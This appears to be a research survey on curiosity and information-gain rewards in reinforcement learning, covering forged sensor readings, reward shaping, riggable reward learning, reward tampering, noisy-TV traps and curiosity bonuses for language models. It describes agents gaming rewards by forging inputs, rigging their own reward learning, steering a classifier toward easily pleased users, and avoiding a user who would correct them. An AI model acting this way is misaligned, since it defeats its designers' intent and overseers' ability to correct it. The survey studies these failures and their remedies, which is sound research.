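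which is positive whenever *p* and *q* differ. The loop pays more when the estimator puts more trust in the sensor. If it treats the sensor as 90% reliable, one forged reading takes the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 and pays 0.531 bits. The contradicting reading takes it back and pays 0.737 bits. The agent earns 1.268 bits and the belief is where it started.

Rewards based on entropy differences cancel over the same loop, +0.531 bits and then −0.531. But the cancellation is easily lost. If the program rewards falls in entropy and ignores rises, the agent gains 0.531 bits per loop. Discounting has a similar but milder effect. If each step's reward counts for 90% of the one before, the fall is worth 0.531 and the later rise subtracts only 0.478, so the agent still gains a little on each loop.

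### Potential-based shaping

The problem with discounting has a known solution, which comes from the study of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, let the designer choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential. For a move from state *s* to state *s′* the program then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps the additions sum to

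Σ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, so no loop can yield a net bonus. Ng and his co-authors proved that a bonus of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that any other form, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) defines the potential Φ(b) over beliefs instead of states, so it can measure certainty. The agents planned only a few steps ahead in a small grid where they had to inspect rocks, sample the good ones and then leave. Leaving gave a guaranteed ten points, and without shaping the agents tended to leave too early. A potential that favoured determining every rock's quality before leaving raised their score on the original reward. The two-page abstract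 states that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but defers the proof to a later publication.

The claim holds even for the inaccurate beliefs of a badly trained network, because the terms in the sum above cancel for any values the program records, provided that each step subtracts exactly what the previous step added. The potential function can therefore change during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes.

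The first term of the sum, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero through discounting in an endless run with a bounded potential, but in a finite run it remains and rewards the agent for the last belief. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes this term, a remedy the 2026 paper credits to Grzes (2017), *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that each transition subtracts the potential added by the previous one, but no transition follows the last state to subtract its potential.

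Suppose the shaping potential is Φ = 1 − H(b), where H(b) is the entropy of the belief about the hidden bit, and there is no discounting. Three forged readings raise the potential to 0.885, and the agent keeps all of it as shaping reward. If the program sets the final potential to zero, the last step subtracts the 0.885, and the shaping total is zero for every policy.

The leftover reward matters even when the agent also has a real task. Suppose the agent has three turns with the sensor and then guesses the bit. Its reward is 1 for a correct guess, plus a weight *w* times the fall in the estimator's entropy. With three real readings, the guess is right 89.6% of the time. But once two readings agree, a third cannot change the guess, so the agent can forge a matching third reading without making its guess less accurate. This raises the expected fall in entropy from 0.594 to 0.691 bits, so forging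 increases the expected total reward for any positive *w*. Once *w* exceeds about 0.49, the best policy is to take one real reading and forge two copies of it. The estimator then always ends at 98.5% certainty, but the guess is right 80% of the time.

Setting the final potential to zero removes both incentives, but the bonus then has no effect on which policy is best. It can only speed up learning of a task that the designer already knows how to reward. If information gain was the only reward, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a genuine reading to an idle turn.

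Under the theorem, shaping also preserves any incentives created by the original reward's dependence on the estimator. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, apply the theorem to a conversational model that must work out what type of user it is talking to. In their formal model, the task reward is an average over user types, weighted by the current belief. This average is the true expected reward if the belief is exact, but if a trained classifier supplies the belief, the agent could raise the average by steering the classifier towards a type of user who is easy to please. Shaping would preserve that incentive. Their entropy bonus, as they define it, also lacks the closing subtraction, so it rewards the classifier's final certainty, and in their experiments it produced what they call "controlling behavior".

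### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Steering a belief towards whatever is easiest to satisfy has a theory of its own. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that learns what its reward should be while it is already pursuing that reward. The learning process is a rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability, depending on the full history of actions and observations. They define two properties:

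- A process is *unriggable* if, whatever has happened so far, the expected outcome of the learning is the same under every policy. The expected outcome is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their final probabilities.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the process assigns the probabilities that Bayesian inference about the environment would give.

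Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an exact posterior averages back to the prior whatever the agent does. The converse can fail.

In their example, a child chooses between banking, which would earn a reward of 10, and medicine, which would earn 1. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles which career counts as the right one. If the child is sure that the parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child expects an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. It can still be influenced, because if the parents disagree, the outcome depends on which one the child asks. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, it can rig the process by asking the parent who will name the career it wants.

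Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might turn out to have. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point that medicine would bring. Yet asking the father would have been better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the optimal agent to choose a policy that is certain to do worse than another policy under all of them.

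They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the parents, some money and a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. When the mother was certain to say banker, the agent walked to her and back before taking the money. It scored 9.5, though going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the same reward function. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent avoided them, continued to give each career equal probability, and took the money. This scored 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 under the doctor reward function. The agent gained by staying uncertain, whereas one rewarded for certainty would have asked a parent immediately.

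Unriggability is a weak safeguard by itself. Suppose the agent swaps the wires of the hidden-bit sensor, which reverses each reading. The estimator's average belief is still 0.5, and three readings still earn an expected 0.594 bits, but expected accuracy falls by 3.006 bits. An auditor who checked only whether the agent's choices changed the average belief would find nothing wrong. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar case in chess. Before a coin toss decides which side the agent plays, the agent can reverse the rule for whose victory counts. The odds stay even, but the agent now has to lose on purpose, which is easier than winning.

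The formal results assume a finite number of steps and an agent that knows the relevant probabilities, including how each history affects the learning. In the proposed counterfactual repair, the agent pursues the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, with a default of walking to the mother, this agent takes the money directly and scores 9.9. Scoring a belief about the hidden bit against the bit's value before the agent touched the box applies the same idea. This approach requires someone to know, or reliably infer, what would have happened. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a designer who wants to keep correcting the agent gives up part of the guarantee.

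### Tampering as a path in a diagram

Armstrong's definitions classify a learning process as a whole. To find which component an agent might attack, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs with nodes for the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else that matters, joined by arrows for causal influence. For the forged sensor the important path is

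action → display → belief → reward.

In a causal diagram, an agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. If every path from the variable to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that influence is possible.

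Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. Function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it. Input tampering changes the information the program receives. In one of their grid environments, an agent earns reward for diamonds that appear in a goal area, and it can tamper with the input by altering its own observations to show diamonds that aren't there. An agent that altered a learned estimator's weights or training data would be tampering with the function, since the estimator is part of the reward computation. Neither category covers an agent that acts on the world to make its own forecast come true.

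One remedy for function tampering is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to a more generous one. If the agent also anticipates how its later self will act under a changed function, it has a reason to protect the current one, and in a gridworld example it avoids the user who would correct it. If it instead plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions, it does not resist the correction.

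A second remedy treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent's only incentive regarding the feedback is then to make it more informative. This result assumes that the feedback does not directly affect the world, that it carries information only about the intended reward, and that the reward does not depend on the feedback itself. An information-gain reward violates the third assumption. The result no longer applies because the feedback determines the belief, which determines the reward, so the feedback affects the reward other than through the agent's later actions.

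Everitt and colleagues point out that even where it does apply, an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more. The designer must also specify by hand how feedback arises from the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relationship. A model of feedback from a roughly rational user will not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. The estimator with the 80% sensor has the same defect, since its model describes only a sensor that nobody has tampered with.

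For input tampering, they analyse Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of the raw observation. An agent that has taped diamonds to its lens still has a record of doing so, and a good predictive model will keep track of where the real diamonds are. For this to work, observations must sometimes reveal the true state, and the reward program must interpret the belief correctly. The second condition can easily fail with trained networks. One model may represent 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while its successor represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the first model would then encourage the opposite behaviour under the second.

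Hibbard's proposal rewards the number of diamonds the agent believes it has delivered, so it does not endorse belief-based rewards in general. Everitt and colleagues leave intrinsic objectives to future work, so their result does not extend to a reward for certainty. They also observe that an agent which shares its camera with the reward program has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs the information itself. That reason disappears when the two have separate inputs, as they do when the agent faces a separate judge.

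### Observers who know the strategy

Economists have studied the case of a separate judge under the name Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her estimate reaches at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the full result.

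With a complete investigation, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. A "guilty" result raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5, which is enough to convict, while the other result lowers it to zero. The judge therefore convicts all 60%, half of whom are innocent, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the test.

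The average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule imposes no other constraint, so the sender can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior. The prosecutor gains because the verdict changes to guilty at 50%, which makes a belief of 50% worth as much to the prosecutor as certainty.

If the sender is instead rewarded for making the judge more certain, as with an information-gain reward, full disclosure is optimal when the judge knows the sender's strategy. This is because full disclosure is optimal when the sender's payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief, and negative entropy is convex. The prosecutor's selective test lowers the entropy of the judge's belief by an average of 0.281 bits, while a complete investigation lowers it by the full 0.881 bits.

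Suppose the judge naively treats every test as infallible. The selective test then moves the average belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.6. A test that returned "guilty" for everyone would move it to 1, and the judge would convict every defendant. A certainty-seeking sender also loses the incentive to disclose. Any result reduces this judge's entropy from 0.881 bits to zero, so a worthless test earns the sender as much as a complete investigation.

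The contrast rests on strong assumptions about the first judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both parties share a prior, that the receiver sees which test the sender chose, and that the sender cannot distort the result. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes the receiver as understanding how the information is generated and therefore having well-calibrated beliefs. A learned estimator rarely fits that description. If the designer freezes it before training, as Li and colleagues do with their reference model, its scoring cannot drift, but it also cannot account for strategies the agent learns later. If the designer retrains it alongside the agent, it fits the behaviour of earlier versions of the agent. Human evaluators also seldom see the agent's strategy.

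An observer's mistaken beliefs can make it either easier or harder to exploit. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) analyses a receiver who holds the wrong prior because they misjudge how two aspects of a question are connected. If the receiver overestimates how often they and the sender want the same action, the sender can mislead them more often and gains at their expense. If the receiver underestimates this, they are harder to persuade than a rational receiver and end up better off.

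## Simulated agents drawn to noise

Viteri and colleagues proved that an optimal agent rewarded for surprise prefers random digits to an informative reading. Experiments with trained agents show how strongly noise attracts them in practice and which changes to the reward prevent this.

### Why noise keeps paying

Most of the experiments start from a reward for prediction error. A network called a *dynamics model* predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the agent's reward is the squared error of that prediction. The network trains on whatever the agent observes, so its errors shrink in familiar places and the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new. This was Schmidhuber's first design for curiosity. Pathak and colleagues revived it in 2017, but their network predicts a compressed description of the image. A separate training task makes that description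 keep what helps to infer which action the agent took, so randomness that the agent cannot influence should drop out of the prediction.

Averaged over what can happen next, surprise has two parts:

average surprise = H(p) + D(p ‖ q),

where p is the true distribution of the next observation and q is the model's forecast. Training can bring D down to zero, but it cannot change H. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, conclude that even with a perfect dynamics model, the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

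A fair coin yields one bit of surprise per flip and a squared error of 0.25 every time, because the best forecast is 0.5 when heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0.

Now suppose the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely. The first flip still has one bit of surprise. If the bias were known, the entropy of a flip would be 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.721 bits on average across the possible biases, so the first flip gives 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bits of information about the bias. The estimator then assigns probability 2/3 to the same face coming up again. The entropy of that forecast is 0.918 bits, so the second flip gives 0.918 − 0.721 = 0.197 bits.

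| Average reward in bits | First flip | Second flip | Third flip | 100 flips in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Surprise, coin of unknown bias | 1 | 0.918 | 0.874 | 74.9 |
| Information about the unknown bias | 0.279 | 0.197 | 0.153 | 2.74 |

### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. With Pathak's filter, the agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although they weren't trained on the score. The researchers noticed no attraction to noise in the games, so they built an environment to test for it.

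The test used a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Its only outside reward was one point for reaching the goal. An agent trained on that reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. Pathak's filter did not prevent the problem. The picture changes when the agent switches the channel, so the picture helps infer the agent's action and the filter keeps it.

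### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a network's prediction can be wrong. The network may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the network may lack the information or capacity to represent the answer, or training may have failed to find the best fit. Only the shortage of examples is a good reason to explore.

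Random network distillation (RND) removes the prediction error caused by randomness and limited capacity by changing what the network has to predict. A *target* network with random, frozen weights converts each observation into a list of numbers. A *predictor* network trains to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has seen, and its squared error is the bonus. The target always gives the same output for the same image, and the predictor has enough capacity to copy it without having to forecast anything about the future.

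To isolate the effect of this change, the researchers also ran their system with a bonus for errors in forecasting the next observation and kept everything else the same. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND agents averaged 8,152 points, while agents rewarded for forecasting errors averaged 400. Agents with no bonus averaged 2,497, so adding a bonus that rewarded noise lowered the average score.

The noise came from "sticky actions", a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. The forecasting agents ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because no model could predict whether one more step near the boundary would take them across.

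According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), RND needs a properly initialised target network, and its bonus disappears as the predictor adapts. RND also rewards rarity of any kind. Once its agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments remained rare in the agents' experience because they are hard to reach. Even with a fixed target, RND can also reward an agent for watching a television that shows pictures the predictor has never seen.

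### Noise that the agent switches on

In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) added a "noisy TV" action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs. They trained agents on curiosity alone. Agents that used raw prediction error, Pathak's filter or RND got stuck on the photographs.

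They also trapped agents rewarded for disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models. In theory, the models should stop disagreeing about noise once they have all learned to predict its average. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that this doesn't happen when the trap contains many new images. In a simpler grid of rooms, where the noise scrambled about half of each observation, agents using ensembles resisted the noise, but agents using RND did not.

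Their remedy has the network predict both the mean of the next observation and its variance, then subtracts the variance from the reward:

r = (s − μ)² − ησ², summed over the parts of the observation.

Here s is what the agent observed, μ is the predicted mean, σ² is the predicted variance, and η sets how much to subtract. For a fair coin with η = 1, the average reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. To learn the variance, the network minimises

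(s − μ)²/σ² + λ log σ².

A larger variance reduces the first term and increases the second. The two effects balance when σ² equals the average squared error divided by λ, whatever caused the error. If the forecast is poor only because data are scarce, the variance can grow to match that error too, and the agent loses its bonus for something it could have learned. Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that the subtraction may remove more or less than the noise. The bonus is meant to send the agent into new territory, but they also warn that the variance estimates can become less reliable the further it goes.

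With suitable settings, noise hardly affected these agents in the grid of rooms, and in the two video games they outperformed every alternative when the television was present. For the video games, however, the researchers set η to 2. The agent then receives an average penalty of 0.25 for a coin flip that the network models perfectly, so it may avoid noisy situations even when they contain something worth learning.

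The grid of rooms needed λ = 0.1. Raising λ to 1 reduced the number of new states visited from 92 to 5 with the television present, but only from 100 to 85 without it. A designer who tested only without the television would have had little warning.

The researchers also found an unintended trap in videos of earlier curiosity agents playing the Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze for another. An agent using Pathak's filter drove in and out of mazes endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor the banks' new positions.

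*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, compared this agent's score with its movements. The score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze the agent covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's second design rewarded the agent for improvements in the predictor instead of for the predictor's error. For example, a network that learns that a coin lands heads 70% of the time lowers its expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. The agent earns a total of 0.04 for this improvement and nothing afterwards, because the remaining 0.21 is noise.

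Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, built a version for large networks called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation. The error model predicts, from the current observation and action, the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made. The reward is

r = predicted log error of the previous version − actual log error of the current version.

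The two versions of the dynamics model predict television static equally badly, so the reward averages zero. On a learnable transition, the reward is positive while the model improves, then falls back to zero. A simpler design would save the previous version and run it again on each observation. Hou and colleagues show that this single comparison can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information, so they use an expected error instead.

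They also prove, assuming independent Gaussian noise, that the reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem only gives a lower bound. Real learning therefore earns a reward, but the theorem does not rule out a large reward for a little learning, which is what an agent would exploit.

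The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The variance method's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two kinds during that time.

Hou and colleagues then built a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 possible states and compared seven methods over ten runs each. LPM agents visited the most states on average in both noisy versions, with 1,434 when the maze had a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 when doing nothing brought up a random photograph. According to the paper's text, LPM also led in the maze without noise, but the paper's chart shows EDT in first place there. EDT rewards observations unlike any earlier in the same run.

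In a further test, the agent controlled a car in a valley, and one extra action froze the car and returned random numbers. The researchers measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered:

| Reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
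| Prediction error minus variance | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error with Pathak's filter | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but without noise LPM covered less than ensembles, EDT and Pathak's filter. Its six-point lead over ensembles in the noisy test is uncertain, since there were only five runs and LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. The variance method lost 60% of its coverage here, although noise had barely affected it in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' grid of rooms. Each method looks best in its inventors' own tests, which is a reason to discount the rankings.

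LPM had the highest score in four of six tests, which covered three Atari games with and without noise. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM needed no more than 20 million steps to start scoring well, while RND needed about 50 million.

The method requires a second network and a store of recent errors to train it on. Hou and colleagues argue that this takes about as much computation as predicting variance and less than an ensemble, but they do not report timings.

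### Explaining an outcome afterwards

Another approach is to check whether an outcome makes sense after the fact. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec et al., 2022) illustrates this with a bet on a hidden die. A player bets on 6 and loses. The player could not have predicted the loss, but someone who knows the rules can infer afterwards that the die landed on 1 to 5, which made the loss certain. Someone who does not know the rules cannot infer this, and might learn something from another bet.

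The system trains a *generator* to encode whatever was unpredictable about each outcome. A second network, the *reconstructor*, reconstructs the outcome from this code, the earlier state and the action. The reward includes the reconstructor's error, so the agent earns nothing from pure chance once the code captures it. But the generator could copy the whole outcome into the code, which would also remove the reward for things the agent has yet to learn. A second term therefore penalises the generator if the code can be predicted from the state and action. For a coin flip, the ideal code is the face that came up, which is independent of anything the agent did.

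Jarrett and colleagues added this to an existing curiosity method, BYOL-Explore, and report state-of-the-art exploration of *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions and no loss of performance without them. Their method can account for a random outcome as soon as the generator has learned to encode it, whereas LPM must compare successive versions of its model. But their method depends on the generator separating chance from everything else. Hou and colleagues did not include Jarrett and colleagues' method in their comparison, so their results don't show which works better.

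### Impossible to predict or just difficult

All these remedies rely on another learned component to decide which errors are noise, and that component can also be wrong. A single bad forecast looks the same whether the outcome was random or the network had not yet learned to predict it. An estimator can only tell the two apart by checking whether more data reduces the error, and the error may persist for reasons other than randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a partial view of the world can attract the agent just as true randomness does.

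A reward for improvement has the opposite problem. Mavor-Parker and colleagues imagine a warehouse robot distracted by other robots whose goals it does not understand. If it were rewarded for surprise, it would keep watching them. With a reward for improvement, it would leave as soon as its predictions stopped getting better, even if a larger network or another day of data would have made the other robots predictable.

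An agent can also earn a reward twice for the same improvement. If training on other things makes the network forget the biased coin, the agent can return, let the network relearn it and earn the 0.04 again. The reward does not penalize forgetting that happens while the agent is elsewhere. Hou and colleagues do not report whether their agents did this.

The test worlds leave out much of this difficulty. In most of them, the experimenter adds a button that only produces noise. The noise carries no information about the rest of the world, so the agent loses nothing by never pressing the button. In a patient's irregular pulse, noise and useful information arrive in the same measurement, so the agent cannot avoid one without losing the other. The agents in these experiments also influence the estimator only through what they observe, and cannot rewrite its memory or change how it computes the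 reward.

### Curiosity bonuses in language-model training

Developers have begun to use similar bonuses to train language models to reason. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that exploration is hard there because usually only the final answer earns a reward, and one early mistake can invalidate a long chain of steps. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many attempted solutions, including bonuses for uncertain output, RND, and novelty scores computed from the model's *hidden states* (its internal activations as it processes text).

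*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies RND to these hidden states while models train on mathematics problems. It trains one small predictor for each layer it uses. In preliminary experiments, several middle layers gave a cleaner signal than the last layer alone. *CURIO* (2026) trains a network to predict how a model's internal representations change as it writes. It adds a bonus for prediction error only when the model chooses a word fragment that was not among the few it rated most probable.

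*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compresses the internal representation of each response in a same-prompt batch to 256 numbers and gives a larger bonus to responses that differ from the rest in directions few others cover. It also tries a "usefulness" bonus based on Schmidhuber's compression theory. According to *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), a method called CDE combines a bonus for text to which the model itself assigns low probability with one for disagreement among several networks that estimate future reward.

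Most of these bonuses reward prediction error, novelty or disagreement, the same quantities that the television inflated in video games. A language model can also generate its own noise, as an agent with the remote control could, because it chooses its words partly at random and each word becomes part of its next input. An improbable word can produce unusual hidden states whether or not it improves the reasoning.

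The main protection is the task reward. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so a model that fills its reasoning with oddities loses reward if they lead to mistakes. The check does not penalize oddities that leave the answer correct. *Rubric Curriculum RL* studies tasks with no checkable answer, where this protection is weaker. It gives its bonuses a weight of only 0.1, which limits what the model can gain from them but does not remove the incentive.

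### People and endless novelty

People can also spend time on novelty that teaches them little. *Novelty is not surprise* distinguishes surprise from novelty, which measures how rarely a person has encountered a state, regardless of what they expected. In a multi-step task, people's choices suggested that they explored to find novelty and used surprise to adjust how fast they learned.

That study left open what people do when novelty is of no use. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 57 people who moved between images on a screen by clicking one of three discs below each image. They had to reach a goal image five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers randomly chose one for each participant and made the other two practically impossible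 to reach.

One image along the route was the equivalent of the television. A disc in that image led to one of 50 other images at random. In each of those, one disc always led back to the route, and the other two led to another random image from the set.

Participants who had found the 2-franc goal kept returning to the random images, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. They had a reason to look, since better goals supposedly existed. But some participants who had found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring the random images, although no goal was worth more. Confusion about the layout does not easily explain this, because when the participants drew a map afterwards, at least 75% correctly drew each link on the path from the dead ends to the last image before the goal.

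The researchers fitted four models to the choices. The model based on novelty predicted them best, ahead of those based on information gain, surprise, or no intrinsic reward. By the fifth round it predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with a third for guessing. Simulated agents that sought information gain eventually lost interest in the random images. The novelty model's better fit is in tension with the research that inspired LPM, which suggests that people monitor their own learning progress.

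The experiment does not show that people would stare at static. Participants chose when to see another image, and Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the task to changing channels or scrolling through social media. Their model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and they say it summarises behaviour and may not describe how people decide. Participants also had 50 images to see and no charge for extra clicks, so they lost little except time by exploring.

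The published figures could understate the attraction. The researchers excluded four people as inattentive for taking more than three times their group's average number of actions after the first round. Three of the four had already found the 4-franc goal.

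## Simulated agents that make their world predictable

Reversing the sign of a surprise reward removes an agent's attraction to noise, because an agent that loses reward for every improbable observation has no reason to watch static. The reversal may also remove its reason to do anything. Psychologists and philosophers argued about this second possibility for years, because one influential family of theories holds that brains work by minimising surprise.

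### The dark-room argument

Theories of *predictive processing* hold that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and tries to reduce the difference between prediction and input. It can do this by revising the prediction or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* extends the idea to all living things. An organism can compute its free energy from its own model, and free energy is never smaller than surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low.

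The objection is that an organism whose only aim is to minimise prediction error should find a dark, silent room and stay there until it starves. *The Problems with Prediction* divides this objection into three parts. The theory seems to imply that animals avoid all stimulation, it seems unable to explain play and exploration, and the obvious fixes may leave it compatible with any behaviour.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston answers that surprise depends on the model used to predict the input. In a dark room, the entropy of the sensory input, H(s), is close to zero. But the average surprise under the animal's model *m*, which he writes as H(s | m), can still be high, because evolution and upbringing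 have given the animal expectations. An animal that expects a rich environment finds the dark room surprising and leaves, while cave-dwelling animals expect darkness and stay.

Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.04 and each of eight other scenes 0.12. Darkness then produces 4.64 bits of surprise per moment and any other scene 3.06 bits, so the animal experiences less surprise outside a dark room. But staring at one of the eight scenes forever produces no more surprise than moving among them. Built-in expectations give the animal a reason to leave the dark room but not to explore. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore treats leaving and exploring as separate questions.

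The expectations must also change little with experience. Suppose the animal gives its built-in model the weight of 100 past moments, then adds one count for each scene it sees. Darkness starts with 4 counts and each other scene with 12. After nine dark moments, darkness has 13 counts and is the least surprising next scene, so the animal no longer has a reason to leave.

Thornton objected that the theory leaves the choice of model open. He imagined four camera robots that see a pink blob at a football match. All four minimise surprise, but each assigns probabilities in its own way. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. Another finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third finds plain areas of colour surprising and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replied that selection would favour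 whichever model had the lowest average free energy in that environment. Clark was not satisfied, because someone would still have to specify the robots' job and the period over which to average.

### Hunger is predictable

Sun and Firestone renewed the challenge in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). Hunger does not obviously drive a surprise-minimiser out of the room, because hunger in a room without food gets steadily worse, which is easy to predict. They credit this point to the philosopher Colin Klein. They add that people also dance, give to charity and ride rollercoasters, which is hard to explain even if exploration might reduce surprise in the long run.

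The remaining reply is Friston's, that people do not expect to linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone accept that this solves the immediate problem, but they compare it to B. F. Skinner's defence of behaviourism. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves with nobody there to reward them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Sun and Firestone argue that self-prediction faces the same dilemma. Either people lack the required predictions and the account is false, or the theorist can posit a matching prediction for anything anyone does and the account explains nothing.

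They also ask why a thirsty person drinks instead of dropping the prediction "I drink when thirsty." Either would remove the mismatch between the prediction and the person's behavior, and dropping the prediction takes less effort. The explanation can't be that the prediction is impossible to revise, because people revise it when they are fasting or learn that the water is unsafe.

In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defend the built-in expectations. They argue that the brain assigns each prediction a *precision*, or degree of confidence, and that when precision is high, the brain acts to make the prediction true instead of revising it. A starving animal, for example, forages because its body still expects adequate glucose. Precision can come from evolution, habit or other people, and in a hunger striker a political commitment temporarily takes priority over hunger.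 They add that people expect and prefer situations in which their prediction errors are shrinking. This idea is close to Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress, and it explains curiosity better than the built-in expectations do.

In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead that an agent which must predict many future observations does better in the long run if it first learns how its world works, even if that means some surprise at first. They formalise this with expected free energy, a quantity that includes a reward for information gain.

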